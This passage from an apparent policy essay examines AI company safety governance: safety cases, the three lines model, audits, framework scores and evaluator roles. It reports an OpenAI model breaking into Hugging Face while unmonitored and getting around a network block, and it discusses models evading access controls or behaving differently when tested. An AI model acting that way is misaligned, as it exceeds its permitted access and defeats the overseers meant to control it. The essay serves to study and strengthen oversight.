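OpenAI's leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the Preparedness Framework, so the people who apply the rules can rewrite them. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI had to halt development of any model that reached the "Critical" level in hacking until the company specified safeguards strong enough for that level. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

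OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety rules only after concluding that its Astra model might already have reached the Critical level, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached it and described the safeguards for its release. OpenAI had slowed training in the meantime, and a company can't foresee every hazard. Even so, it was working out what Critical safeguards should be while the release of a valuable model depended on them, which is the situation a technical authority outside the launch decision is meant to prevent.

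A change to OpenAI's monitoring shows why a fixed requirement is worth having. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because, according to the company's chief scientist, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing needed. A research manager under pressure would be tempted to save that 20%, but can no longer skip monitoring just by judging that a model is probably harmless.

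### Safety cases

Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The reviewer's job is to look for gaps in the argument.

Suppose a company claims that its model evades access controls in fewer than one of every 10,000 tasks, and its evidence is 400 test tasks without an evasion. The reviewer should reject this claim, because a model that evaded controls once in every 200 tasks would still have a 13% chance of passing all 400. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 test tasks without an evasion. Even that would prove little if the model could distinguish tests from real work, so the company also has to argue that the model behaves the same way in both.

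AI developers do not always supply this argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises one published example that goes straight from test evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case written to justify a decision that has already been made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The paper replies that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence throughout development, but the quality of the case still depends on a reviewer who can send it back.

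### The three lines model

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement known as the three lines model. Traders and lenders must manage the risks they take. A risk department sets limits and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both and report to the board. An AI company could divide the work the same way.

| Group | In an AI company | What it would do if a model evaded access controls |
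|---|---|---|
| Operating teams | People who build and ship models, including embedded safety researchers | Find the cause and fix it |
| Risk oversight | People who set safety limits and challenge test results | Decide whether the model is within the limit and whether to grant a waiver |
| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | Check that such cases reach the oversight staff and that waivers have good reasons |

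The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibility in much the same way. Its preferred arrangement is for a company to have severe risks monitored by an executive who is not also responsible for research or product development. OpenAI's merger makes this harder, because Mia Glaese and her boss, Mark Chen, are both responsible for research. OpenAI could give the job to its chief compliance officer, or show that a different arrangement meets the same duty.

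Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also hard to place in the model, because the officer both approved launches, which is an operating decision, and oversaw compliance with the policy.

In 2013, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had given banks a false sense of security. It found that responsibilities had become blurred and that staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the people making money. This fits the statistical evidence that a risk officer's standing matters more than simply having a risk officer.

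### Internal audit

An internal auditor checks whether the company's controls work and whether people follow them, but does not decide whether a model is safe to release. For example, the auditor might take 20 recent decisions to give staff access to new models and look for the review behind each one. If the company had skipped the review in one case out of ten, the auditor would have an 88% chance of finding at least one skipped review.

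*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers what internal auditors should examine. Audits of the model itself show its dangers most directly, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release and soon go out of date. Audits of the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, are cheaper and stay useful for longer. Audits of governance, including board oversight, release gates and the power to override them, are the cheapest and stay useful longest because governance changes slowly.

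That last assumption seems doubtful for young companies. OpenAI has reorganised its safety function so often that an annual audit of its governance could be out of date before the next one began.

Audits are also hard to time because new models come out so often. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major AI model about every 110 days, which means three or more between annual audits. More frequent audits would take up more of the safety team's time. Gomez and colleagues suggest varying the frequency by subject and adding quick reviews when something changes.

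For staffing, Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The executive can examine the most sensitive material and show the specialists only what they need. An internal auditor has wider access than an outside one and can follow a problem for years. The main weakness is that an internal auditor is less independent, especially in a company whose founders still run it. Gomez and colleagues did not test their design at an AI company, so its benefits are still a reasonable inference from other industries.

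### What a framework score measures

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, scored the published policies of 12 companies in December 2025. It rated each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, drawn mostly from risk management in older industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process.

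Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The governance scores were 49% for Anthropic, 38% for the Emirati company G42, 35% for OpenAI and 12% for Google DeepMind, with a median of 20%. A company that copied the best governance practice on every criterion would have scored 75%. This suggests that companies could improve a lot by adopting what their competitors have already written down.

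The policies were least likely to include checks on management. Eight of the 12 scored zero for having a senior risk officer, and seven, including OpenAI's, scored zero for internal audit. None of the companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The scores apply to documents, and a company may do more or less than its document requires. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its test results, despite a commitment to share them. The South Korean company Naver scored higher on governance than Google DeepMind (18% to 12%), but this doesn't show that Naver's safety reviewers have more influence.

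The method also gives credit for having a process, whether or not it is any good. OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee but only 50% for that committee's ability to challenge management, because leadership can act without it. The first score alone would make the problem look nearly solved. SaferAI also helped write G42's policy, which came second on governance, though the researchers disclosed this and published the reasons for every score.

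### Outside auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that outside auditors should interview staff and have access to training processes, governance records and figures on how the company divides its computing power, as well as the finished model. With this access, auditors could have settled whether OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get computing time, as Jan Leike complained.

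The proposal has four levels of assurance, which describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can judge only a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and look at the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want leading developers to reach this level soon. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet practical.

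The difference would matter in a case like OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026. An auditor at the lowest level could test Astra and report on its hacking ability. At the second level, the auditor could also read the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, ask the group's members about it and find out who decided to slow development.

Companies routinely show their financial accounts to outside auditors under confidentiality agreements, so secrecy need not prevent audits of AI companies. But a company normally chooses and pays its own financial auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. They also recommend standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before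 people move between an auditor and a company it audits.

Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI and would probably gain work if it were adopted. That is a reason to examine the details closely, but the case for outside checking also has support from industries in which they have no stake.

One proposal is for audit findings to expire once their assumptions stop being true, and for auditors to repeat parts of the audit after a new release or a serious incident. A reorganisation of the safety function should also trigger a repeat, since it can immediately change who sees a warning.

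### Evaluators inside companies

OpenAI has begun trying something similar. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot includes a secure workplace at the company, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a way to settle disputes. Evaluators like these can see a model before release without answering to the people who built it. But the pilot is voluntary, so OpenAI could end it or narrow it.

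Amodei wants the law to require leading AI companies to have outside evaluators working inside them. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. A large company can afford evaluators more easily than a small competitor can. Evaluators costing $10 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales and 10% at one with $100 million.

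This is a real danger, but a law can reduce it by exempting smaller companies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act already applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The objection also does not address whether evaluators would find hazards that a company's own staff had missed or kept quiet about. The criticism would apply more to a law that let each company choose its evaluators than to one that gave the choice to somebody else.

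### Duties to name people and protect staff

Companies that sign the EU's code must define who is responsible for overseeing severe risks, managing them, monitoring them and checking that the whole process works. METR (2025) published a template to help companies comply, with a section on these responsibilities. Under the code, companies should also give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power.

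OpenAI's public description of who is responsible mostly covers legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees severe risks for EU purposes. A regulator can use this to identify which company to fine, but an engineer with a worrying test result has to look elsewhere to find out whom to call.

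California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. This makes promises more serious, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that writes "we may pause development" is much harder to fine than one that writes "we will pause development".

The same law protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. If they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, it may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also have an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally share reports with directors every quarter.

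This gives embedded reviewers a limited way around their own boss. The protection does not cover telling a journalist. Whether it would cover the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 depends partly on what they disclosed and to whom, which is not public. The protection also depends on a person's responsibilities, so an engineer who notices a danger by chance may have to rely on more general employment law. An employee who lost their safety duties in a reorganisation could also lose the protection.

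### Which roles would survive a reorganisation

A role is safest when the person reorganising the company has no power to abolish it.

| Role | What fixes it | Who could remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company policy | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Company policy | Anthropic's leaders, with the board's approval |
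| Outside evaluators at OpenAI | Voluntary agreements | OpenAI or the evaluators |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Terms agreed with two attorneys general | OpenAI only with difficulty, because of those terms |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's governing documents | Those with the power to amend the documents |
| Staff reporting channel | California law | State lawmakers, or federal lawmakers who override them |

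OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows that naming a role in a company document does little to protect it. In May 2026, the framework listed the Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it. By August, the person in that job had moved to other work, and OpenAI was in a public dispute over whether the Preparedness team still existed.

The roles with the strongest protection are also the furthest from the technical work. A board committee or a trust can outlast several reorganisations, but its members won't be reading training logs when a model first gets around a network block. The staff who do read those logs can be moved under a new manager within a week.

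A contract or a law could protect the connection between the people who decide and the people who check the decision, as the FAA's rule on reorganisations does for delegated engineers at aircraft makers. An AI company could make a similar agreement with its board committee or an outside auditor. Before moving its safety reviewers, the company would have to explain who would receive their warnings and who could act on them. Launches that depended on their review would wait until the committee or auditor agreed to the move.
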